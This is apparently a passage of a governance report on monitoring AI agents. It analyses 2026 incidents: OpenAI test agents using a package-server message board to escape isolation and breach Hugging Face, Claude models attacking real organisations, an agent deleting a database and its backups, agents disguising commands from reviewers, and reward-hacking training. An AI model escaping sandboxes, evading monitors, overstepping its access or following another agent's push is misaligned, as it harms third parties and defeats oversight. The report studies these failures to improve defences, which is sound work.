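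### Why incident counts can mislead

Better monitoring can make an organisation's record look worse. Suppose the refund agent makes ten serious errors a year and the bank notices two. After the bank adopts a framework, the errors fall to six, but its staff now notice five. Recorded incidents have more than doubled, although errors have fallen by 40%.

A fair test would measure errors the same way with and without the framework, for instance by planting test claims. A bank with many agents could apply the framework to a random half of them first. If it expected the share of agents with a serious error in a year to fall from 20% to 10%, it would need about 200 agents in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

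Neither the surveys nor the incident reports contain such a comparison. Case studies can still show whether a company had a control, whether it applied it, and when the control might have interrupted the events. They can't show how many incidents the same control prevented elsewhere, because companies rarely publish reports when nothing goes wrong.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. The agents had no direct internet access and weren't supposed to communicate with each other, but they could download software through an internal package server. They used that server to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private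 code repositories.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. The technical report gives the dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board on the package server, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
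- On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline and revoked credentials, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't realise how significant the messages were. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. A day later it connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack.

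OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the intrusion began and about eight weeks after the first sighting. Better detection alone wouldn't have been enough, because responders lacked a clear rule for when to stop a test. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, and they understood much of what was happening.

OpenAI had also left out controls that it used elsewhere. Many agents shared one credential for the package server, contrary to the principle that each agent should have its own identity. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company monitored the written reasoning of many other agents, but not of those in these tests. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. This was reasonable, but it made isolation much more important.

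The agents' persistence made matters worse. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept trying other methods, and the tests gave them no good way to stop.

Cleaning the server removed the messages, but the clean-up also had to cover model training and the rest of the environment. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the first message board was in use, and OpenAI thinks that training probably made the idea of building another more obvious. On 19 July, agents running a different model used secret key material that earlier agents had left in storage to regain administrator access.

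Some agents also adopted goals from others. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. The first agent's decision to continue is a clear example of goal drift during a task. It is harder to say whether the agents had drifted from approved behaviour over a longer period, because they were running an experimental model with no approved baseline.

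METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The Decoder had earlier reported that they wanted to steal test solutions, but many already had the answers and wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Restricting access to the answers would therefore not, by itself, have removed the main motive.

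### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

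In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model compromised a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, about three months after the earliest, in April. Preparing for an outside review by METR led staff to find a fourth in August, before the reviewers had started work. Staff were collecting transcripts when they found it. It dated from January, about seven months earlier, and the first search had missed it.

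Irregular and Anthropic could have prevented the incidents by checking the internet connection before each test. Live monitoring and clear limits on which systems Claude could attack might also have helped. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Researchers then restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the evidence that the target was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic later concluded that the models had interpreted evidence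 in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. It also said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

That correction is relevant to any framework that relies on logged reasoning. If the refund agent writes that a customer has authorised a disclosure, the bank should check the authorisation itself.

### PocketOS and the role of access

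The PocketOS deletion in May was simpler. IT Brew reports that the agent found mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the database and its backups in response. If the chief executive is right that the agent had blanket permission, requiring approval before deletion would probably have prevented the loss, and backups that the agent couldn't reach would have limited it.

| Case | Controls missing or not applied | Time to detection | Persistence, drift or access |
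|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A rule for stopping tests, separate credentials, monitoring of agents' reasoning | Nine days from the intrusion; about eight weeks from the first sighting | Persistent effort and access, with goal drift in some agents |
| Anthropic's tests | Verified isolation, clear scope, live monitoring | About three months for the earliest of the first three cases; about seven for the fourth | Open internet access and persistent effort, with no clear drift |
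| PocketOS | Least privilege, approval before deletion, protected backups | Probably very short, because the database was gone | Too much access |

Drift detection would have helped little in at least two of these cases. PocketOS needed narrower permissions, and Anthropic needed a closed connection. A company with a limited budget should therefore probably restrict its agents' access before buying a sophisticated drift monitor.

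Three cases aren't a representative sample. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar made his own count of roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI laboratories disclosed between July and October, and he estimates that the true number is over 80. He gives further examples of slow detection, including an Anthropic model's false tip to police in Philadelphia, which went unnoticed for 72 days.

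### Tests of individual controls

The closest thing to comparative evidence comes from the developers. After the breach, OpenAI tested how often its models attacked systems outside the exercise, with and without the instructions and harness it gives customers. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness could reduce such attacks more than a hundredfold.

A hundredfold reduction is large, but it can still leave many attacks when a company runs many agents. If 20% of unprotected agents attacked outside systems, the reduction would leave 0.2%, or 20 in every 10,000. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the company would still have needed strong isolation.

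OpenAI also replayed the incident through its current monitoring system, which would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the company had improved its searches for this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the investigation, so the system may do worse against a new kind of attack.

In Anthropic's replay, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The safeguards in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but these missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. The bank could reduce this risk by giving one monitor the refund agent's actions without its explanations.

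Another experiment supports controls on training. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or made it possible. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It had not misbehaved as much before this training. The test was artificial, because another AI model simulated all the tools, but it includes the before-and-after comparison that the wider evidence lacks.

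Even a good control can fail if people override it. Anthropic had automated checks for such flawed training tasks before the incidents, and flagged more than 10% of its tasks during a review that began in April. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so those flawed tasks stayed in training longer.

### Changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the pause on 18 August. On 26 August OpenAI still had its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It also kept many workloads for its Astra models paused until it could move them to more secure environments, and it acknowledged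 substantial costs and delays.

The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects responders to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June a test could continue unless somebody made the case for stopping it, whereas staff now have to show that it is safe to continue. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem, so a pause should follow within about an hour. That would have been fast enough in the Hugging Face case if the replay is accurate, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that is about to delete a database.

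OpenAI now also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is adding separate layers of network isolation and building a way to stop all tests of one type at once. In training, it is rewarding models for recognising an impossible task and asking for help or stopping safely.

Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside parties and, for a shorter time, its own cybersecurity tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, with a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. In tests, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

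Anthropic asked outside testers to commit to rules on isolation, monitoring and scope. Under these rules, testers should verify the environment before every test and confirm that each exercise has a solution. They should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because a false description can lead the model to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

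These measures address the failures that the companies found, and many would be useful to a bank. But the companies both chose the measures and reported on them. Anthropic searched recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems, though it did find several configuration errors that models had exploited.

### Internal audit, certification and outside evaluators

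Internal auditors can check whether staff carry out a control in daily work. For the refund agent, they could reinvestigate a random sample of the drift alarms that staff had closed. If staff had wrongly dismissed one alarm in ten, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of containing at least one such mistake. The auditors should report to someone other than the head of the card business, who may want the agent to keep working.

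Certification gives outsiders some assurance, but only about what the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system, so a bank could hold a valid certificate while its refund agent drifted. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, has more specific controls, such as one on preventing leaks of personal information. Either certificate reflects what an assessor examined at the time. If the bank later changes the model or lets the agent accumulate months of notes, it needs to test the agent again.

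Outside evaluators can investigate in more depth, as METR did at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

OpenAI set the period that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that some of its editorial decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response or planned repairs, so the report doesn't show whether the new controls work.

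The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they say these agents were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised one command as another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but an auditor should prefer records from the systems an agent acted on.

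METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with a possible extension, and covers transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic also lets its employees share confidential information with the investigators. Both arrangements still depend on the company's consent.

### How audit taxonomies cover agents

An auditor needs tests as well as access. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, show how an audit can turn a general risk into a grade. Their example is a model that reveals personal information from its context:

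1. The auditor measures how often the model reveals an email address under three conditions: with no example of such a disclosure in the prompt, with one example, and with three.
2. An early version of GPT-4 revealed the address in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials respectively.
3. The auditor converts these rates into severity scores of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale that runs from 0 to 5.
4. The worst score determines the grade, which is E, the lowest.

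Using the worst score makes sense because the average disclosure rate, 45%, would hide how easily the model's protection collapsed. But the example uses published benchmark results for an old model, and its severity thresholds are a first attempt. Eticas carries out AI audits, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

The taxonomy covers 70 types of risk and links them to 18 other frameworks, including the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and AIUC-1. Its category for agentic AI started with only seven types of risk. Eticas has developed its main testing method for five other areas, but has demonstrated the full process only for privacy and bias. An auditor could therefore use the published example to test whether the refund agent's model reveals an email address, but would need a different test to check whether the agent sends a card history to a hotel on its ninth step.

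Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the major regulations having come before agents were widely used. They do include drift in the taxonomy, under bias, and recommend monitoring over time. A single audit of the refund agent could show whether it treats customers fairly today, but the bank would have to repeat the same tests to find out whether that had changed.

### Where the law gives guidance weight

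The EU AI Act makes some monitoring mandatory. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend its use if they find certain serious risks, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Logs kept for only that minimum would have covered the 84 days that OpenAI reportedly took to notify Australia, but not the seven months that Anthropic took to find its January incident.

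These duties would probably not apply to the refund agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not handling card refunds. According to National Law Review, the EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

The Act also leaves much of the detail open. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that its requirements depend on evaluators turning words such as "accuracy" into measurable tests, but give them little help. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes to a learning system that the provider specified in advance. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plans. It is less clear how the rule would apply to an agent that changed gradually through its stored notes, with no single modification to assess.

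In the US, voluntary guidance mostly gains force indirectly, through bank examinations, negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance. A law can recognise such guidance more directly, but that recognition can end quickly, as it did when Colorado repealed its original AI law.

A contract can make guidance binding sooner. The bank could require the developer of the model it rents to give notice before changing it, report incidents within a fixed number of days and preserve the relevant logs. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get all these terms, in which case it could keep its own records for longer and give the agent less access.
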